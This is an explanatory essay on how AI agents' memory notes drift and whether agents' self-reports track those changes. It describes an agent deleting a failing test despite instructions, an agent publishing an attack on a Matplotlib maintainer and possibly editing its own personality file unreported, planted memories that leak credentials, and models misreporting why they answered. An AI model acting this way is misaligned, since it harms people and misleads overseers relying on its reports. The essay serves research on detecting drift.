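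This kind of error is hard to catch in a self-report. An agent that had switched tools could cite a real lesson about a real failure, and an owner who checked would find both. The owner would see the mistake only by comparing the lesson with the tool's long-run record. An agent can also cite a lesson that doesn't support its choice. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools if an error came up during a run, but the new session gave it as the reason for starting the next run with the other tool. The agent was open about which note it had followed but had misapplied it.

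### How rewriting turns a preference into a rule

Notes that start out accurate can become false as models rewrite them. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, give the example of a user who likes mildly spicy food. One summary drops the word "mild", a later one has the user loving very spicy food, and the assistant ends up suggesting ghost pepper wings. The example is made up, but a lesson about refunds could easily go the same way:

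1. "Two customers whose orders arrived broken were happy with a quick refund."
2. "Customers are happy with quick refunds."
3. "Customers expect quick refunds."
4. "Offer refunds early."

No single edit looks outrageous. The first edit removes the mention of broken orders, the second turns a reaction into an expectation, and the third turns the expectation into an instruction. If the agent has only the last line and someone asks why it refunds early, it may describe what customers in general want, even though all the evidence came from two people with broken orders.

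Lam and colleagues suggest keeping an unchangeable log of the original observations and correcting the notes against it at regular intervals. If each rewrite adds an error of at most ε, T rewrites can add a total error of up to T × ε. Correcting the notes after every N rewrites limits the error to N × ε, plus whatever the corrections miss. With nightly rewrites and weekly corrections, the limit after a year would be about 7ε instead of 365ε. This assumes that the corrections work, but a model that misreads the log could miss an error or add a new one.

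Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured the damage from rewriting. They took 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 always solved without notes. The model then turned correct solutions to those same puzzles into general lessons, updating the lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds of this, it solved only a little over half of the puzzles with the lessons in front of it. (The abstract gives 54% as the share it failed, but in the body of the paper that is roughly the share it solved.)

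When the model instead wrote its lessons with all the solutions in view at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 repetitions. So rewriting seems to do harm mainly when the model works from its earlier lessons and a small piece of new evidence. In a larger test with 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one round of piecemeal updates and 38.5% after ten.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models grouped unrelated cases together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson held, and fitted lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. The broken orders are an example of dropped conditions.

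Stronger models don't avoid the problem entirely. In another test, agents had full control of their memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without notes to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without notes to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still above where it started.

These scores measure whether notes are useful, which is not quite the same as whether they are true. A vague lesson can be true but useless for solving a puzzle. But a lesson that no longer states when it applies usually covers cases where it doesn't hold, and an agent that repeats it will be wrong about those cases.

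### Tying a note to its source

If rewriting does harm by separating lessons from their evidence, keeping the two together should help. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested such a system, WikiTrace, in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. Each lesson links to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the complete log of that run. WikiTrace never rewrites or deletes a lesson, so it also avoids the gradual hardening described above.

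The researchers first examined 355 cases in which an agent failed a task with its notes after solving it three times without them. An AI judge traced 52% of the failures to a note the agent had followed. In 70 of those, the note was wrong. In 41, the agent applied a valid note where it didn't hold, and in 45 it misused the note in some other way. In the remaining 28, it followed one note when it had a better one.

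They then ran an agent on eight sets of tasks. It scored 79.5 on average without notes, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their links. Among tasks the agent normally solved without notes, it failed 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with both. When the researchers ran it again without notes, it failed 9.7% of them, so some failures that seem to be caused by memory are ordinary variation between runs.

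In one crafting game, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent followed a link to the log of the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked, and used it. When it had the same lessons without links to the logs, the agent followed the wrong lesson and failed.

Reading the sources may not account for the whole gain. The agent with links also had a prompt that encouraged it to check doubtful lessons, and it did better than the agent without links even in runs where it opened none of them. In those runs it reported using fewer of its lessons, so the prompt may have helped by itself by making the agent more willing to doubt them.

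When an agent explains why it refunds early, a link from its note "refunded customers rate us highly" to the original tickets would let it discover that the customers had really praised the fast replies. But as Lee and colleagues point out, a link only makes checking possible, and the agent has to decide to follow it. Even on hard tasks, their agent opened a source in only 44% of runs on the text-based games. The links were most useful after something went wrong, such as a failed action. An agent explaining its refunds has no failed action to make it suspicious, so its owner may have to tell it to check.

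OpenClaw has a limited version of this. When its dreaming process adds an entry to MEMORY.md, it requires the rewritten file to include a reference to the lines the entry came from. Those lines are often in the daily notes, which the agent also wrote, so the reference may point from one condensed note to another.

### Notes that another process wrote

Dreaming, a process that runs between an agent's sessions, also makes it harder to tell who learned a lesson, because much of MEMORY.md comes from it when an owner has turned it on. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes the process as opt-in and disabled by default, so it has shaped only some agents' notes.

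Anthropic offers a similar feature, still in research preview, to developers who build agents on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, a separate job reads a store of memories and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. It then writes a new store that merges duplicates, replaces contradicted entries with the latest value and adds new insights. The developer chooses which Claude model does this and can give it instructions, for example to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. The job leaves the old store unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

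Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds that developers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically, and that dreaming combines what several agents have learned. A different model may therefore have written a line in an agent's memory, drawing on conversations the agent had no part in and following instructions it never saw.

If the refund company also had a sales agent, a shared dreaming process might store the lesson "customers respond well to generosity" from sales calls. The refund agent could later tell its owner, "I've learned that customers respond well to generosity." The lesson might be true, and might even be the reason for the early refunds, but the agent would be wrong to imply that it had learned this from its own work. To discover the mistake, it would need a label naming the lesson's source or access to the transcript of the dreaming job,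 which Anthropic keeps after the job ends.

A separate process may write notes as good as the agent's own, because it can look at many sessions together, and the puzzle experiments suggest that models write better lessons when they have all the evidence in view. The refund agent doesn't remember writing its own notes, so without a record of authorship it can't tell them from notes written by another process. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) found that agents also tend to accept entries that someone else has planted about their past.

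### Who wrote MJ Rathbun's SOUL.md

In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's maintainers, rejected the code, and the agent published a roughly 1,100-word attack on him. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a social experiment.

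The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md, which Shambaugh reproduces in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Nobody has shown who wrote the file's most important lines. The agent may have rewritten its own personality until it turned hostile, as people often say when they cite the case.

| Line in SOUL.md | Evidence about who wrote it |
|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | The spelling mistake suggests a person |
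| "Champion Free Speech" | The text after it misspells "amendment", which suggests a person, but the operator doesn't know when the line appeared |
| "Don't stand down" | The operator doesn't know when this line appeared either |
| "This file is yours to evolve" | It matches OpenClaw's default file |

The punctuation is a weak clue to who wrote "Don't stand down". In the published file, that passage has curly apostrophes, while the other passages have straight ones. Shambaugh noticed that the operator's own post also had curly apostrophes and the agent's posts had straight ones. So the operator may have typed the line in a word processor and forgotten about it, but anyone could have pasted the text in from elsewhere.

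Several other lines read more like AI writing. The agent had permission to edit the file, and it could have picked up ideas on Moltbook, where the operator says it spent time early on. The file still contained the default instruction to tell the user about any change. If the agent added the two lines itself, it either didn't report them or reported them in a message the operator overlooked. The latter is possible, since the operator's replies were mostly five to ten words long.

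Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. The 75% includes both the possibility that the operator made SOUL.md combative and the possibility that the agent changed it over time, and Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere between the two. The operator has reason to play down their part. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so some of the agent's behavior may have changed for reasons that SOUL.md could not show.

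In a later paper, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) treat the case as more settled than this. They cite it as a documented case of personality drift, and they withheld write access to SOUL.md from their own 13 agents to prevent the same thing. Their experiment does show how much the file can affect behavior. Among four agents that differed only in SOUL.md, the average length of an agent's posts and comments ranged from 9 to 261 words. However, the prompts included an instruction to act according to the SOUL.md personality, which probably made the effect larger.

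Who wrote SOUL.md matters a great deal for a self-report of change, though it matters little for predicting what the agent will do next, since the same file should produce much the same behavior whoever wrote it. If the operator wrote the combative lines at the start, the agent's priorities may never have drifted. If the operator added them later, a person changed the agent's priorities. It would be right to say that the agent changed itself only if the agent added the lines.

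MJ Rathbun published its own description of the file, in which it wrote, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me." That was a fair answer given what the agent could see. But its copy of the file lacked the last several lines, which in the operator's version end with the invitation to evolve the file.

A dated history of SOUL.md, like the one Hazel_OC reported keeping, would show when the two uncertain lines appeared. Transcripts of the sessions in which they were added could then show whether the operator had asked for them. Shambaugh has only the operator's account and the agent's public activity.

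## How to test whether a report follows the change or only the text

Taking away an agent's notes and asking again doesn't show whether it knows about its drift or only reads about it, because the notes are also what made it drift. Liang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 a coding task with a test that no honest solution could pass, and instructed it not to modify the tests. It left the test alone in all six runs without memory, but cheated in all six runs with notes from earlier tasks. In the published example, it cited its note, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate and deleted the failing check.

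The agent's explanation was probably right, since the cheating stopped once the notes were gone. But an agent without the notes has no drift to report, so a useful test has to leave the current notes in place and vary only the change log.

### Four versions of the refund agent

Suppose a researcher sets up many copies of the refund agent, all with the same weights and the rule "offer refunds early" in AGENTS.md. In half of them, this rule replaced the owner's rule on 14 May, and the ticket logs contain early refunds only after that date. The other half have had the rule since their first day, and their ticket logs contain early refunds throughout. Some agents in each half get a change log that records the 14 May edit, and the rest get a blank one. The researcher then asks each agent whether its priorities have changed since it started.

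The table gives the share that report a change. The numbers are invented.

| | Log shows the edit | Log is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Rule changed on 14 May | 80% | 32% |
| Rule never changed | 75% | 30% |

An edit in the log raises the share of agents reporting a change by 48 percentage points among agents whose rule changed and by 45 among the others, an average of 46.5. A real change raises the share by 5 points when the edit is in the log and by 2 when the log is blank, an average of 3.5. These agents repeat what they read in the log and hardly track the change itself.

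An owner with accurate logs could not tell whether the reports follow the change or only the log. Among changed agents, whose logs all show an edit, 80% would report a change, compared with 30% of unchanged agents, whose logs are blank. This difference would look like self-knowledge. Only wrong logs can show where it comes from, much as choice blindness shows up only when the photographs are swapped.

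If the 32% and the 75% were swapped, the averages would swap too, and a real change would affect the reports far more than the log would. That pattern would show that the reports track real change, since most agents would report a real change that was missing from the log, and most would deny a change that appeared only in the log.

They could do this only by checking the tickets. All the agents have the same weights and current notes, so without the tickets, two agents with the same log would read identical text, and any difference between their answers would be chance. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent checks its log against what it did, not whether it can introspect. To test introspection, the researcher could give the same records to retrained agents and to agents that were not retrained, and compare the two groups.

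If the test shows that agents only repeat the log, owners can read the log directly and should put their effort into keeping it accurate. If agents do track the change in their values, their reports are useful when the log is incomplete, and a report that contradicts the log is a reason to investigate. Comparing an agent's report with one from a clean-context copy given the same files would show whether the agent adds anything beyond those files.

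### The nearest experiments

Nobody seems to have run this test on agents with notes, but several experiments have part of its design.

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered a random half of the written reasoning of four open models and asked the models whether anyone had changed it. The models did no better than guessing without a warning about possible changes, and usually only slightly better with one, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

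The models also struggled to locate changes. When the researchers told them that a step was missing or paraphrased, the models found it in only a few percent of cases. They found an inserted, irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. An agent might therefore notice a bizarre entry in its change log but miss a plausible false one. These models were working on exam questions, though, and the researchers couldn't test the leading commercial models, which don't let outsiders insert reasoning.

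*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that a report can track an internal change, from an experiment that varied the model's internal activity separately from the text. The researchers put a random word into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When they also planted the matching concept in the model's internal activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as its own more often and made up a reason for it. Planting the concept after the word had no similar effect.

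The visible text was the same each time, so the model's answers must have depended partly on its earlier internal activity. This is a form of tracking, although the model invented the reasons it gave. But the experiment used single words within one conversation, and by June the refund agent no longer has any of its internal activity from 14 May.

An agent's ability to detect a change also depends on what evidence it still has. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes an informal study in which researchers corrupted entries in an agent's working memory during tasks it otherwise solved. When they altered a stored fact after the agent had cleared its conversation history, the agent never recovered, because it had nothing to check the fact against. An agent with a false change log and no tickets would likewise have nothing to check the log against.

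A single session may also be too short to show how much a log affects an agent. When Cerruti and colleagues wrote an agent's actions back into its history once, they found no measurable effect, but damage built up when they repeated this over several rounds.

Nakayashiki's study of lucky and unlucky tool choices came close to the right design because its new sessions differed only in the memory they received. It measured which tool each session chose. It would also have tested self-reports if Nakayashiki had asked each session whether its preference had changed, and why.

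### When few agents have drifted

Even reports that are often right about drifted agents can be mostly wrong overall if drift is rare. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 agents have drifted, and that the invented rates of 80% and 30% apply:

- Of the 50 drifted agents, 40 report a change.
- Of the 950 others, 285 also report a change.

Of the 325 agents that report a change, 40 have drifted, or about 12%. An agent's denial is more useful, because only 10 of the 675 agents that deny a change have drifted.

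Reducing false alarms would help more than catching every case. Even if all 50 drifted agents reported a change, only 15% of reports would be right. If the false-alarm rate fell from 30% to 3% instead, 58% would be right.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that, on a related task, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected concepts researchers had planted in their internal activity about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. At those rates, nearly every report of drift would be right, but 40 of the 50 drifted agents would go unnoticed. Nobody has measured the equivalent rates for changes in an agent's values.

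The 5% is also a guess, though drift is probably uncommon in any one edit. Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026), in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, argue that the vast majority of changes to agents' files are benign. In their test, GPT-5.4 compared the text before and after each of 68 edits to skill files and correctly judged every time whether the edit made the agent more or less inclined to seek sensitive data. But they had written every edit to have one effect or the other, so the test didn't measure how often GPT-5.4 would raise a false alarm about a harmless edit.

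An owner can make reports of change more likely to be right by questioning only agents that already look suspicious, such as those whose refunds have jumped. If half of these agents had drifted and the original rates still held, 73% of their reports of change would be right.

### Replaying a decision without the cited note

The two-by-two experiment tests whether an agent detects that it changed. An owner can test the agent's explanation by rerunning a decision without the note the agent cites and checking whether it acts differently. This test has to target a particular note, whereas Zhao and colleagues damaged whole categories of notes at once.

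Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, developed a method for this:

1. They restore the agent to the moment before an action, including its tools and surroundings.
2. A model rewrites one memory to remove the suspect instruction while keeping the harmless facts.
3. The agent continues from that point with the original memory and, separately, with the rewritten one. Both runs use the same random seed, to reduce differences due to chance.
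4. The researchers check whether the next action changed, and whether a successful attack, a policy violation or a failure at the task went away.

They do this three times for each memory and take the majority result.

Their example of an airline-booking agent shows why reading the memories isn't enough. The agent retrieved five memories, and the one that looked most suspicious was harmless. Another, which looked routine, supplied an attacker's payment address, and the agent stopped leaking the user's credentials only when the researchers neutralized that memory.

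In the researchers' tests, only about 3–11% of retrieved memories caused drift, and other models had difficulty identifying these memories by reading them. On the hardest benchmark, where the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and a perfect score was 1, random ranking scored 0.04 and Claude Opus 5, the best of these models, scored 0.13. A small model that the researchers had trained on replay results scored 0.24, so it also missed many of the memories that caused drift.

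Replay is slow for a busy agent, because each retrieved memory requires another run through the rest of the task. It took about 20 times as long as the trained model, which added 1.52 seconds per task. An owner who wants to check one explanation would need fewer runs, since three pairs would cover one cited note.

The method has two weaknesses as a test of ordinary drift. The researchers tested it on memories that an attacker had planted. It also changes one memory at a time, so it can miss drift caused by many entries together.

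An owner also needs to replay the right decision. Suppose the refund agent attributes its early refunds to the lesson about ratings. If the owner replays a June ticket without the lesson but leaves AGENTS.md unchanged, the agent will probably still offer the refund, because that file still contains the rule. This wouldn't refute the agent's report, since the lesson may have led it to write the rule. To test that, the owner would have to replay the 14 May session from before the agent edited AGENTS.md, and few owners will have saved enough to do so.

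Removing the whole lesson may still be too crude to show whether ratings were the reason. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stored records but swaps which result belongs to which action. In tests that included GPT-6 Astra, swapping the scores changed the models' decisions, but moving intact records around did not. The refund agent's owner could swap the ratings in the May records so that the customers without refunds appear to be the happy ones. If the agent still wrote "offer refunds early", that would be evidence against its explanation that ratings were the reason.

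Xu and colleagues also built pairs of simple memory systems that matched each other's choices, both with their memory and without it. Moving the records around changed 54–80% of the choices in one system of each pair and none in the other. So an owner who only switches the memory on and off can miss what the agent is responding to. For language models, the researchers ran each version twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical runs, since a model may change its answer even when nothing else has changed.

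### Comparing the explanation with the replay

A replay can come out in four ways, each of which calls for a different response from the owner.

| | Action changes without the note | Action stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cited the note | The explanation has support, and editing the note should help | The note wasn't needed, so look for another cause |
| Agent did not cite the note | The explanation left out a cause | The agent was right to leave it out |

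In *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models written skills for solving logic problems. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had used the skill, then compared the answer with one from a run without it. They use the term "performative use" when an agent says it used a text that made no difference, and "silent uptake" when it doesn't report a text that did make a difference.

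The models claimed to have used the skill in 95% of 3,600 runs. Removing the skill changed the answer in 32% of the runs where they claimed to have used it and in 34% of all runs, so the claims did not help identify which answers depended on it. In a separate test, teams of agents received no skill, but in 77–100% of runs they still named one or gave a source for it.

This standard is strict because a model can follow a procedure and still reach the answer it would have reached without it. The model could then truthfully report using the skill, but it would be misleading to say the skill was why it answered that way. Most of the models were small, and the skills never changed. Hu and colleagues leave long-lived agents to future work.

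When models explain their answers, they can also leave out a cause that the researchers know was there. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted into three models' reasoning a reason to omit an obvious item, such as Einstein from a list of great scientists. The share of answers that included the item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%. When asked about the omission, the models disclosed a plausible inserted reason in 14–71% of cases and an extreme one, such as hatred of humans, in 1–18%. Otherwise they often gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields.

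Notes from a file may be easier to acknowledge than inserted reasoning. In a small case study, a model attributed the omission to the user's request when the same hint appeared in the user's prompt. A replay would be most useful where the true reason looks bad, since the models were least likely to disclose such reasons.

### Changing the situation instead of the note

A replay can show that a lesson caused a decision, but the lesson may still be wrong for the case at hand. Tran, Huang and colleagues keep the memory fixed and change the situation in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026). They use "false memory" to mean a learned belief that no longer fits, not a record of something that never happened.

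In one experiment, the memory contained film reviews in which every positive review had the tag "[!]". The researchers then added the tag to negative reviews. A model that had learned to judge the reviews should call these negative, while one that had learned to look for the tag would call them positive. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity shifted in this new situation, and whether the shift crossed a boundary that marked the memory as false, instead of waiting for the model's answer.

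Across four settings, this method separated false memories from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.76–0.97, compared with 0.50–0.68 for a measure based on the model's confidence in its answers. The method requires access to the model's internal activity and a set of suitable questions, and these tests used a small Llama model.

The refund owner probably can't look inside the model but can still test how it responds to different tickets. If the lesson came from two customers whose orders arrived broken, the owner could give the agent a sample ticket from someone whose order arrived intact. If the agent offers a refund anyway, it is applying the lesson too widely, and "I refund early when orders arrive broken" would be an inaccurate self-report. The owner would still have to look up the two original orders to check whether they arrived broken.
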